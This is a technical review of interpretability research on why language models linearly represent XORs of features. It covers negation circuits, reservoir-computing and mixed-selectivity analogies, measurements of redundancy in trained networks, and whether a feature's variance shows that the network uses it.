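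Doan and colleagues searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activations that carries this XOR. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part from another prompt, the answer changed as the XOR predicts in more than 99% of cases. Scrambling it reduced accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than scrambling a random part of equal size. This part also worked for "failed to", so it doesn't depend on the word "not". However, when the events match, the XOR determines whether the answer is "true" or "false", and they could not distinguish a representation of the XOR from one of the decision itself.

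### Is there a general habit of combining features with "not"?

Shah's reply depends on a model combining "not" with many features before it is clear which results will be needed. Doan and colleagues tested a case where the XOR has no use, because the assumption concerns PlaceB instead of PlaceA and the answer is "undetermined" whatever the negations are. A model that combined the negations anyway might represent their XOR the same way as when the assumption concerns PlaceA.

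Doan and colleagues took the XOR's part of the activations from prompts where the events didn't match and inserted it into prompts where they did. When the two prompts had the same XOR, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in only 0.1–13.5% of cases. The models may compute the XOR only when the events match, or they may represent it differently when the events don't match. The first possibility would be evidence against the idea that models compute combinations indiscriminately, but the experiment can't rule out the second.

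*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding up separate contributions from "not" and "amphibian" cannot give the right answer, because "not" on its own favours no particular animal. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attention first carries "not" to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then build a representation of the negated phrase and pass it to the end of the prompt, where it promotes suitable answers. The models also suppress the negated concept directly, but to a lesser extent.

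This operation is general, since it works for many different words, and the models use its results. Their accuracy on negated prompts was only 45–58%, but adding "not" shifted the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Attention in later layers often overrode the negation by promoting words associated with the negated one. Restricting that attention raised accuracy in all six models tested, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

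The operation appears to act on the phrase after "not", so it explains has_not⊕label better than it explains has_alice⊕has_not. "Alice" comes at the start of the text and is not negated. If the activations at the negated phrase also encode the speaker's name, the same neurons might mix in "Alice", but has_alice⊕has_not would then be a side effect of a useful operation.

### Computing before knowing what is needed

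Marks suggested another way a network could compute XORs without a specific use for each. The first few layers might combine everything, while later layers combine features only when there is a reason to. This would explain XORs of words such as "Alice" and "not", but not necessarily XORs that involve truth, which becomes available in later layers.

The essayist Gwern replied that this is less odd than it seems, and compared it to reservoir computing. There, a fixed random recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back into itself) computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and training fits only a linear readout to select the useful ones. Gwern argued that a transformer's early layers are in a similar position, because they have no record of earlier processing that could summarise the task and their activations still concern mostly local text. It may therefore be useful to compute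 many complicated functions first and let later layers select those that suit the prompt. Gwern also compared this to interpretability studies in which models retrieve everything that might be relevant and then discard most of it.

The argument combines two kinds of selection, the first of which happens during training. Gwern suggested that most of a network might be speculative, existing so that learning can exploit a random function that turns out to be useful. But gradient descent changes weights according to their effect on the current loss, so it doesn't select functions for uses they might acquire later. Unused functions could still help learning in this way, but something other than their future usefulness would have to produce them. Laubrock's results may be an example of such help, since further training taught two models to answer with an XOR that was already readable. In OLMo 2,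 though, that training also changed the representation.

The second kind of selection happens while the network reads a prompt. Many models can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Such a model may need a combination that no single fixed weight could have selected in advance. Training on many such prompts could therefore favor computing a wide range of combinations, even if the model never uses most of them. Any particular XOR that is never selected would still be incidental.

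Gwern tentatively derived several predictions:

- As a network approaches perfect prediction, XORs without a clear use should disappear.
- Training that encourages sparsity should remove them, and so should distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.
- Deleting them should make in-context learning and transfer learning (adapting to a new task) worse.
- Recurrent networks, and others that compress their input, should compute fewer functions speculatively.

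The prediction about sparsity and distillation doesn't distinguish this account from the redundancy account, because both procedures may also remove spare copies of features. The prediction about deletion is more informative, because if XORs are only by-products, deleting them without disturbing anything else should do no harm.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have discussed a similar idea, called mixed selectivity, for years. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of task variables. Nonlinear mixing produces interactions between the variables and raises the dimension of the population's activity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that this is useful because the number of classifications available to a linear classifier grows exponentially with that dimension. For example, if the effects of three true-or-false features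 only add, their eight combinations occupy three dimensions, and a linear classifier can compute 104 of the 256 Boolean functions of those features. If nonlinear mixing spreads the combinations over seven dimensions, the classifier can compute all 256.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) estimated this dimension from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. According to Shi and colleagues, the estimate reached its maximum once the researchers enlarged the recorded population by resampling. A simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, stayed below the maximum. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the dimension fell on trials where the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the monkeys relied on the mixed responses.

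*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports recordings from mice that had to turn left or right according to the XOR of two cues. When a mouse chose wrongly, each cell in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR, even though the cues were the same. The difference was smaller in the visual cortex. Both findings are correlations, so the mouse's choice may not depend on the XOR signal. Whatever caused the error could also have weakened the signal.

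Mixed selectivity alone is poor evidence that a network uses the combinations it computes, because random connections produce it too. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the neurons in simulated reservoirs showed it.

A brain can have high-dimensional representations that still support generalisation. *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) reports both properties in monkeys. Linear decoders for several task variables generalised to conditions outside their training data, and linear classifiers could also read many other groupings of the conditions. The two properties seem to conflict because a strong interaction between features makes the effect of one depend on the other. But if the conditions form a slightly bent square, its sides remain nearly parallel, which allows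 generalisation, and XOR is still readable if the bend is large compared with the noise.

Learning changes this geometry. When Wójcik and colleagues recorded from monkeys learning an XOR task, the prefrontal cortex at first encoded all the available variables, but its activity became increasingly low-dimensional once the animals had found the combination that predicted reward. This resembles the reservoir argument, in which a network computes many features before the useful ones are selected, except that here the selection happened during learning rather than from layer to layer.

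Cross-generalised decoding of the XOR improved strongly as the monkeys learned. In this test, a decoder learns to distinguish an XOR-true case from an XOR-false one and is then tested on the other two. On the cube, a decoder trained on (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) gives the remaining two corners the same score, so it does no better than chance. The decoder succeeds if the basic features fade and the XOR direction remains. The test is therefore more sensitive than ordinary decoding to a reorganisation around the XOR. Wójcik and colleagues point out that a signal for expected reward or a planned movement could produce the same improvement.

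### What mixing costs

Mixing features can make them harder to recover. Suppose one neuron responds to ¾x + ¼y and another to ¼x + ¾y, each with independent noise of variance σ². Solving for x gives 1.5 times the first response minus 0.5 times the second, so the variance of the estimate is (2.25 + 0.25)σ² = 2.5σ². If each neuron responded to only one feature, the variance would be σ².

Orhan and Ma studied this drawback in 2015 for populations of neurons that respond to weighted averages of two stimuli. According to Shi and colleagues, mixing reduced how accurately an estimator could recover the separate stimuli. In numerical comparisons, it did more damage than halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability relative to the mean. Orhan and Ma suggested that mixing might suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli instead of the stimuli themselves.

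A language model can avoid much of the interference from unused combinations. Its weights can be negative, its neurons have thresholds that can suppress interference, and its residual stream can carry the basic features forward alongside their combinations. An unused XOR still adds some interference, but if the amount is small, training puts little pressure on the model to remove the XOR. Finding an XOR that adds little interference in a trained model is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

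## How much redundancy trained networks contain

A random nonlinear layer makes the XORs of all pairs of n features readable only if each feature has the equivalent of about n/2 copies. The utility explanation requires no copies, so it matters how many a trained network has. Most measurements come from image classifiers, and few count copies in the sense that the n/2 estimate requires.

### Neurons that can replace each other

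Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, set the others to zero, and measured the accuracy without retraining the network. Above a certain size, a subset classified almost every training image correctly. That size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The layers therefore contained about ten, five and five separate groups of neurons that could each classify the training images almost perfectly, which the researchers call clones. Once a layer is wide enough to have clones, their number grows in proportion to its width.

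A linear map could also reconstruct the full layer's activity almost perfectly from a subset of about this size. The remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, and the gap between the subset's test error and its limit shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Averaging w independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, so the researchers describe clones as copies that differ only by independent noise. But these networks are deterministic, so the "noise" must itself be a function of the image. It could include XORs of features, which the researchers did not look for.

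Clones appeared only when the network classified all its training images correctly and training included weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer got about 8% of the training images wrong, and it had no clones. Large language models do not predict every token of their training text correctly either, so these results give little reason to expect clones in them.

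Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found a weaker kind of redundancy that does occur in networks trained on ImageNet. They took a random subset of neurons from the layer before the output and fitted a new linear probe to them for a different set of images. The table, based on their results, shows roughly how many neurons a probe needs to reach 90% of its full-layer accuracy.

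| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

Classifying CIFAR-10 images takes 100 to 200 neurons whether the layer has 384 or 4,096, so most of a wide layer is redundant for that task. In ResNet50, distinguishing 102 kinds of flower takes four fifths of the same layer. A layer's redundancy therefore depends on the task and can't be described by a single number.

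The neurons also need not be duplicates. Once a subset included more than about 20% of the layer, it did about as well as the same number of principal components (the directions of greatest variance), as would happen if the neurons were all different mixtures of a few strong directions. Such a layer would fit the redundancy account as well as one with literal copies, since random weights act on both in the same way. However, only a linear step separates this layer from the output, so its redundancy can't produce XORs inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found similar trends in intermediate layers, where redundancy could produce them.

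There is less evidence of this kind for language models. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that BERT, a Google language model, kept its performance with most of its dimensions removed. The researchers fine-tuned the model for each task, which may have moved information into the remaining dimensions, and they left GPT-style models for future work.

### What repeated erasure counts

Researchers often look for redundancy among directions using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They fit a linear probe for a feature, take its direction ŵ (scaled to length 1), and replace every activation h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, which removes everything along that direction. They then fit a new probe to what is left and remove its direction too, repeating until a new probe does no better than chance. They often take the number of rounds as the number of directions that carry the feature.

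Trained networks can hold the same information in many dimensions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models with 128 dimensions to track the running parity of a string of bits (the XOR of all the bits so far), then removed one dimension per round until a probe could no longer read the parity. This took 66 rounds on average in one architecture, Mamba-2. In most of the others, the probe could still read the parity in at least some runs at the limit of 100 rounds. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models with 768 dimensions, and the probe fell to chance within 256 rounds in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang concludes that the wider models hold the information far more redundantly. The results don't establish this, because 256 rounds remove only a third of a 768-dimensional space, whereas 100 rounds remove most of a 128-dimensional one.

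The number of rounds is also an unreliable measure of the number of copies, even when the procedure runs to the end. Jiang gives the example of an activation (y, y), which contains two copies of a feature y. If the first probe uses only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y), so a second round is needed. But a probe that weights both coordinates equally has the direction (1, 1)/√2, and removing that leaves (0, 0). A penalty on large weights favours the equal weighting, so a penalised probe could erase a thousand noiseless copies in one round.

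INLP can also take several rounds when there is only one copy. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* with two independent, normally distributed quantities, S and N, where the feature is whether S is positive. If the activation is (S, N), one round removes the feature. The activation (S + N, N) contains the same information, but the probe has to recover S by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves (S + 2N)/√2, from which a second probe can still predict the sign of S correctly about 65% of the time. INLP therefore requires a second round, even though the feature has only one underlying dimension.

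Jin and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations of a related task with finite data. Erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with unmixed coordinates, but took at least two rounds in all 20 runs at each of five strengths of mixing. So the number of rounds can be higher or lower than the number of copies. The number of rounds does give the size of one subspace whose removal makes that kind of probe fail, though removing a much smaller subspace may be enough. For a true-or-false feature, the erasure method in *LEACE* needs to remove only one dimension to make the two class means equal, because it accounts for how the coordinates vary together.

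Other recent measurements in language models have similar limits. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined arithmetic in three models and found that the subspaces its probes used for individual concepts had a median of 9 dimensions, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199. Nine dimensions need not indicate redundancy, since the mean activations for the ten values of a digit can span that many. The subspaces of different concepts also overlapped heavily, partly because many of the concepts are functions of the same digits, so each concept does not have its own separate set of dimensions.

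*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that a single direction distinguished reasoning tasks from factual recall exactly as well as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. The paper interprets this as evidence against an encoding spread over several directions. The result is evidence against directions that each carry part of the distinction, but not against redundant ones. If several directions all carried the same information, combining them would add nothing, and one direction would still match the full probe.

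### Why training might produce copies

Copies could be useful because averaging them reduces error. If m neurons carry a feature with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the error of their average has standard deviation σ/√m. A trained network usually has no random noise when it runs, but interference from other features can have the same effect. Averaging would produce the 1/√w law that Doimo and colleagues observed. In one of their networks, clones continued to improve for about 20 epochs (passes through the training data) after the full network had stopped making errors on its training images, and the test error fell slightly during those epochs. This shows that copies help, but it doesn't show that training produced them because they help.

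Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, should make copies even more useful. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being off, a feature carried by one neuron is missing from a tenth of the training steps, but a feature carried by three is missing from only one in a thousand. The evidence that dropout increases redundancy is mixed. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of small networks that computed logic gates, including XOR. *RED* (2021), a paper on compressing networks, reports that dropout in the last layer of an image classifier increased the share of parameters that merging neurons could remove. But when Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, the redundancy hardly changed. They suggest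 that a sufficiently wide layer becomes redundant even without dropout.

Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explain that weight decay spreads weight evenly over many inputs. If a neuron's weights on m copies of a feature must sum to 1, the penalty is 1² = 1 when all the weight is on one copy, and m × (1/m)² = 1/m when each copy has a weight of 1/m. Weight decay therefore favors using copies that already exist, but this doesn't explain where they come from.

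Weight decay neither encourages nor discourages copying whole ReLU neurons. A neuron contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the next layer. Doubling w and halving a leaves this contribution unchanged, so training can balance the two, and the smallest possible penalty is then proportional to |a| times the length of w. Splitting the neuron into m identical neurons, each contributing 1/m as much, leaves the total penalty the same. However, *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) proves that if two neurons with nearly the same input weights serve different outputs, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the weight decay penalty. With weights of length 1, for example, two separate neurons have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a shared one has a penalty of √2.

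Weight decay can make many neurons in a wide network compute the same function. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on a function that needs only two. The network first fitted the data with neurons whose weight vectors pointed in many different directions. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and the neurons that stayed active gathered into two tight groups. Within each group, the neurons computed the same function up to scale. In a transformer trained on a small artificial task, strong weight decay also aligned the rows of the matrices that determine attention weights. These results agree with the finding that clones need weight decay, although nobody appears to have shown the same process in a large language model.

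Such condensation makes the features a layer passes on more redundant, which should help the next layer produce incidental XORs. But a probe can separate one XOR from the others only when the neurons that compute them have different weights. If the next layer's neurons have also condensed into a few groups, they compute only a few distinct functions. Redundancy from weight decay could therefore come with fewer readable XORs than the n/2 estimate allows.

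Spare width is the best-supported condition for redundancy. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer neurons before the output, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and with eight neurons a probe needed about 90% of them. Doimo and colleagues found that widening the intermediate layers of a narrow network made it redundant, but widening only the last layer did not.

The training data may also be redundant. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, split ImageNet photographs into bands of coarse and fine detail. People cannot recognise the images in one of the finer bands, but a network trained on that band alone classified images with 65% accuracy. A network could therefore detect the same object several times from different parts of the signal, although networks trained on whole images relied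 mostly on the components with the greatest variance. This source of redundancy is probably unimportant for the XORs in Marks's main experiment, because "Alice" and "not" each occur only once in a statement and the model itself would have to make any further copies.

### Redundancy in a network short of dimensions

Superposition seems to leave no room for copies, because a network that has more features than dimensions should not give several dimensions to one of them. Elhage and colleagues measure the number of dimensions that a feature has to itself as

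D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where W_i is the feature's vector, Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features. Two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions have D = ½ each. The sum includes the feature itself, which contributes |W_i|², so D can never exceed 1.

This upper limit makes sense because copies of a feature within one layer, like those in Roger's toy experiment, amount to a single, stronger direction, so copying does not in itself use up dimensions. The network uses up dimensions by keeping other features from interfering with each copy, so that a probe can read the feature from any of them.

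The n/2 estimate is largely compatible with superposition because it counts only the features that vary in the probe's dataset, whereas superposition concerns all the features that a network can represent. For example, a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions could represent a million features in superposition. If only 50 of them vary in a set of short statements, there are still about 100 dimensions for each of those 50, four times as many as the estimate requires.

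Storing rare features takes much less width than storing copies. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k of m features are on at a time, the width needed to read them all linearly is roughly proportional to k² log m. With k fixed, going from one million features to ten million increases that width by only about a sixth. Keeping ten copies of every feature in separate blocks of neurons would take ten times the width.

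Theory partly supports a compromise in which frequent or important features have copies while rare ones share space. In the toy models of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), training allocates capacity according to how much it reduces the loss, so the most important features get a full dimension, some share dimensions, and the least important may get nothing. But the paper's measure of capacity, like D, can't exceed one dimension per feature, so the theory doesn't predict copies. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found many features in superposition in the early layers of language models and neurons dedicated to single high-level features in the middle layers, but a dedicated neuron doesn't show that a feature has copies.

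Nobody appears to have tested directly whether networks represent common features along several separate directions. The closest thing to a test uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of these dictionaries and found that the entries with the largest share of the total activation were also the most redundant, meaning that different entries had almost the same direction. This may only be because the autoencoder listed one of the network's directions several times, so the finding does not show whether the network itself uses several directions for a common feature.

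Some evidence suggests a trade-off between the number of features and the redundancy of each. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively contains, and found that dropout reduced that number. Dropout would have this effect if it made networks use capacity for copies of features, though the estimate doesn't detect copies directly.

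Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, gives a similar hint. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that toy models trained this way dropped more features and had less superposition. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in adversarially trained image classifiers. A network that keeps fewer features has more room for each, which would explain both results. But the pattern does not always hold, since Bereska and colleagues found that networks with ample capacity could gain features from adversarial training on simple tasks.

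### Do language models have enough?

Small image classifiers seem to meet the requirement of n/2 copies easily. Doimo and colleagues estimated that the activations of their CIFAR-10 network had an intrinsic dimension of 12, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbours. With 512 neurons, there are about 43 for each coordinate, when only 6 are required. But this calculation is generous, because points on a curved surface can spread through many more linear dimensions than their intrinsic dimension. The number of features a neuron effectively receives may therefore be well above 12.

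*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) provides the nearest equivalent for language models. It found that in Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings was about 98% lower than their actual number of dimensions. At the same ratio, embeddings with 5,120 dimensions would have an intrinsic dimension of about 100, almost exactly the largest n that the estimate allows. This agreement is a coincidence and does little to confirm the estimate. The embedding figure describes the whole vocabulary before any layer has processed it, whereas Marks's probes read the activations at a full stop, about halfway through the model, on a narrow set of statements.

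Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to activations in image and language models, including GPT-2. They could often still reconstruct the original input by searching for an input whose activations matched the noisy ones. This result indicates that real inputs occupy a small part of the activation space, but the method measures redundancy for the whole input, not for any particular feature.

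It is therefore unknown whether language models have enough redundancy to explain their readable XORs, and Roger's doubt remains reasonable. Measuring how much of the variance in a typical neuron's input comes from a and b could settle much of the question without counting copies. Under the formula for features of unequal strength, the signal in a layer with 5,120 dimensions equals the interference when a and b each account for about 1% of that variance. At about 2% each, the signal is twice the interference, and a probe would be right about 98% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for has_alice and has_not in LLaMA-2-13B.

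## How strongly used and unused features are represented

A feature's salience is the variance of the activations along its direction. If the features a network uses always had high salience and its by-products always had low salience, an experimenter could use salience to tell them apart. Marks and Shah first brought up salience to explain why linear probes work on new data.

### Why probes generalise despite XORs

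Suppose an experimenter trains a linear probe for feature a on texts where feature b is always false. On those texts a⊕b equals a, so the directions for a and a⊕b both predict the label perfectly. On texts where b is true, a⊕b is the opposite of a, so a probe that used only the a⊕b direction would always be wrong. Marks pointed out that a fitted probe would use both directions, and that if the two were equally salient, the probe should fail on texts where b is true.

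If a and b have a scale of 1 and their XOR has a scale of r, the four cases have coordinates (x, y, z) of (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, r), (0, 1, r) and (1, 1, 0). If the scatter is the same in every direction, the best probe points along the line between the two training cases, so its score is x + rz. The training cases score 0 and 1 + r², so the threshold is (1 + r²)/2. When b is true, the case without a scores r² and the case with a scores 1.

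If r = 1, both new cases score 1, exactly on the threshold, and the probe is right half the time. If r is smaller, both fall on the correct side, and their distance from the threshold, as a fraction of the training distance, is

(1 − r²)/(1 + r²).

The table gives the result for a probe whose training margin is two standard deviations of the scatter.

| Scale of the XOR | Its variance relative to a | Margin kept when b is true | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true |
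|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 50% |
| ½ | ¼ | 60% | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| 1/10 | 1/100 | 98% | 97.7% | 97.5% |

The damage shrinks with the square of r because a fainter XOR both moves the activations less and gets less weight from the probe. Shah had made a similar point without the fitted weights. If a is twice as large as the XOR, even a probe that weights both directions equally classifies every case correctly, though by the same arithmetic the margin falls to a third of the original.

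In practice, probes often generalise, though they tend to get worse as the new data become less like the training data. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks found that a probe for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice" also worked on those beginning with "Bob". The XOR of has_alice and has_not also seemed to be represented weakly. When Marks plotted the activations along their principal components, has_not seemed to lie along the first and has_alice along the third, while their XOR only became visible from about the sixth.

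Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse, and the formula may explain why. At layer 7 of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, the truth direction that reverses under negation carried about 3.8 times as much variance as the general truth direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, r² is 3.8 and the fraction is about −0.6, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank false negated statements above true ones, as their early probes did. The failure described in the puzzle therefore does occur in language models, in this case for a strongly represented XOR.

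A faint XOR protects a probe's accuracy only if the scatter along the XOR direction stays large. If the scatter shrinks in proportion to the XOR, a probe with no penalty on its weights can compensate by weighting that direction more heavily. Its accuracy where b is true then drops back to 50%, however faint the XOR is.

Marks and Shah disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah thought it was an ordinary misleading correlation in the training data, the kind that causes failures even without XORs. Marks thought XORs made such correlations much harder to avoid, since the training texts would have to vary in every feature the model represents. By the arithmetic above, the texts only have to vary in the features whose XOR with a is strong, or is faint but has almost no scatter.

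### The cost of reading an XOR

The readout formulas for Newgas's toy circuit in *Compressed Computation* show how much more weight an XOR requires. Treated as vectors, the coefficients for a single input and for an XOR have lengths of

√(16 + 16 + 64/9 + 64/9) ≈ 6.8 and √(400/9 + 400/9 + 1600/9) ≈ 16.3.

The XOR readout is 2.4 times as long, so its penalty on squared weights is 5.8 times as large. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights could instead favour the XOR in some versions of the circuit.

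The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. A real probe weights individual neurons, and the XOR readout relies most on the rarest class of neurons. For the shares of neurons given earlier, this raises the ratio of lengths from 2.4 to about 3.5. Allowing each readout a constant offset lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

However, a probe in Marks's puzzle only has to separate the cases it was trained on, and the smallest weights that do so mix the two complete readouts. For Newgas's circuit, one can calculate that mixture from the table of neuron outputs, ignoring the other inputs. When the second input, b, is on, the probe still ranks the cases correctly and keeps 87% of the separation between them. But b also raises all the scores, which leaves the case where only b is on almost exactly at the threshold. With any noise, the probe would misclassify about half of those inputs. So in this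 circuit the XOR does little harm to the ranking, and most of the lost accuracy comes from the effect of b on its own.

### Faint features that networks use

A faint XOR needs large readout weights, which make a regularised probe less likely to use it and are also a disadvantage for any later layer that reads it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a feature's faintness is evidence that it is unused. They trained networks to compute several features that all had the same role.

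In the basic experiment, an MLP with four hidden layers took a list of bits as input and computed two properties of it through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was the parity (XOR) of four other bits. The two properties were independent, and by the end of training the network computed both correctly on every held-out input. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained.

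*Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the network's representations, while the parity explained only about 5%. The parity's direction was about a third as long as the easy property's. Yet the network needed both properties to produce its outputs.

An intervention confirmed that the network used both properties. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a property, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. This could reverse the network's answer about that property for every input without changing its answers about the other. Reversing the parity answer took a smaller change because the two classes lay closer together. A faint feature can therefore be easier to alter than a strong one, so faintness doesn't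 mean that a feature is unimportant.

The parity was also missing from the leading principal components. It appeared on the third when the network learned one easy feature alongside it, on the fourth with two, and on the fifth or sixth with three or four. In Marks's city statements, an XOR first becomes visible around the sixth component. Those statements surely vary in more than four simple ways, so this is about where one would expect an XOR that the model uses to appear.

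Features closer to a two-way XOR gave similar results. The researchers trained small transformers on 128 datasets of letter sequences to report eight features. Some features were exact matches to a short string, some required all letters but one to match, and one was the parity of four matches. For a two-letter string, "all but one" is the XOR of the two matches. In the layer before the output, exact matches generally explained the most variance, the all-but-one features less, and parity the least. In a separate experiment with MLPs that learned four features each, adding linear features to the set noticeably reduced the variance explained by the other features, including XOR, so the strength of an XOR depends partly on what else the network computes.

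Two causes accounted for most of the gap between the easy bit and the parity. One is that networks learn simple features first, and the features they learn first end up stronger. When the researchers trained a network on the parity before introducing the easy bit, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. It can build a⊕b from "a or b" and "not both", or from "a but not b" and "b but not a". Measuring only the XOR misses the variance due to these intermediate results. When the researchers trained on the parity first and also counted all the variance due to its four input bits, the gap vanished.

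Salience also varied for reasons unrelated to complexity. Features that were true of 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features true of half. In the transformers, features that came earlier in the output explained more variance. The variance explained by the easy bit kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the parity. Copying the easy bit onto four or eight inputs strengthened its representation slightly, but the gap was nearly as large without copies.

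The bias toward easy features has exceptions. Image classifiers with skip connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although shape was harder to learn. MLPs trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature at the end of training, though transformers trained with dropout kept the usual bias. These are all small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the gap between easy and hard features may not carry over to language models. Even so, the gap shows that a weakly represented feature isn't necessarily unused. Most XORs in a language model would have the same disadvantages as the parity, because they are nonlinear and the model can learn them only after the features they combine.

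### Strong directions with little effect

In at least one language model, strong representation does not imply use. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) examined the final activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions, and found that two directions carried 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along those directions while keeping the mean barely reduced prediction quality.

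Quemy also pushed the activations by the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the next-token probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

| Directions | Average change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 |
| Eight chosen at random | 0.56 |
| Eight to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 |

In GPT-2, the high-variance directions had about a fifth of the effect of random ones. This pattern is partly specific to GPT-2. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered most for the output. But Qwen models had a similar concentration of variance in their middle layers.

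The low-variance directions were essential to GPT-2's predictions. Keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions of its final activations raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a larger effect in the middle of the same model, where keeping only eight directions, with about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Quemy reports that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a part of a much larger model's activations that carried under a tenth of the activity, but removing it made multi-step reasoning collapse.

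Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it. This is nearly exact for small changes. If the variance along a direction is v and the output's sensitivity to it is κ (the second derivative of the divergence), then holding the activation at its mean along that direction changes the output by about ½κv. An XOR with a hundredth of a basic feature's variance would matter as much as that feature if its κ were a hundred times larger, which a later layer can achieve with weights ten times as large. Salience measures only v. Salfati also argues that importance must be spread widely because sensitivity is roughly uniform, but under the formula, uniform sensitivity would leave importance as concentrated as the variance.

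Treating every readable direction alike, regardless of its variance, would not help either. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that only two dimensions of the last hidden layer in their basic experiment can affect the outputs, because there are only two outputs.

### What training does to features it does not need

The strength of a feature's representation could still indicate whether a network uses it if training reliably weakened unused features. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) studied this with image classifiers. Each picture showed an object with one of several shapes, textures and colours, and each network learned to classify only one of these three properties. The researchers then trained linear probes to read all three from the upper layers.

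Features that the networks did not need were less readable than in untrained networks with the same architecture, but could still be read with better than chance accuracy. Training sometimes made potentially useful features less readable too. When colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied mainly on colour, and shape became less readable in some layers than before training.

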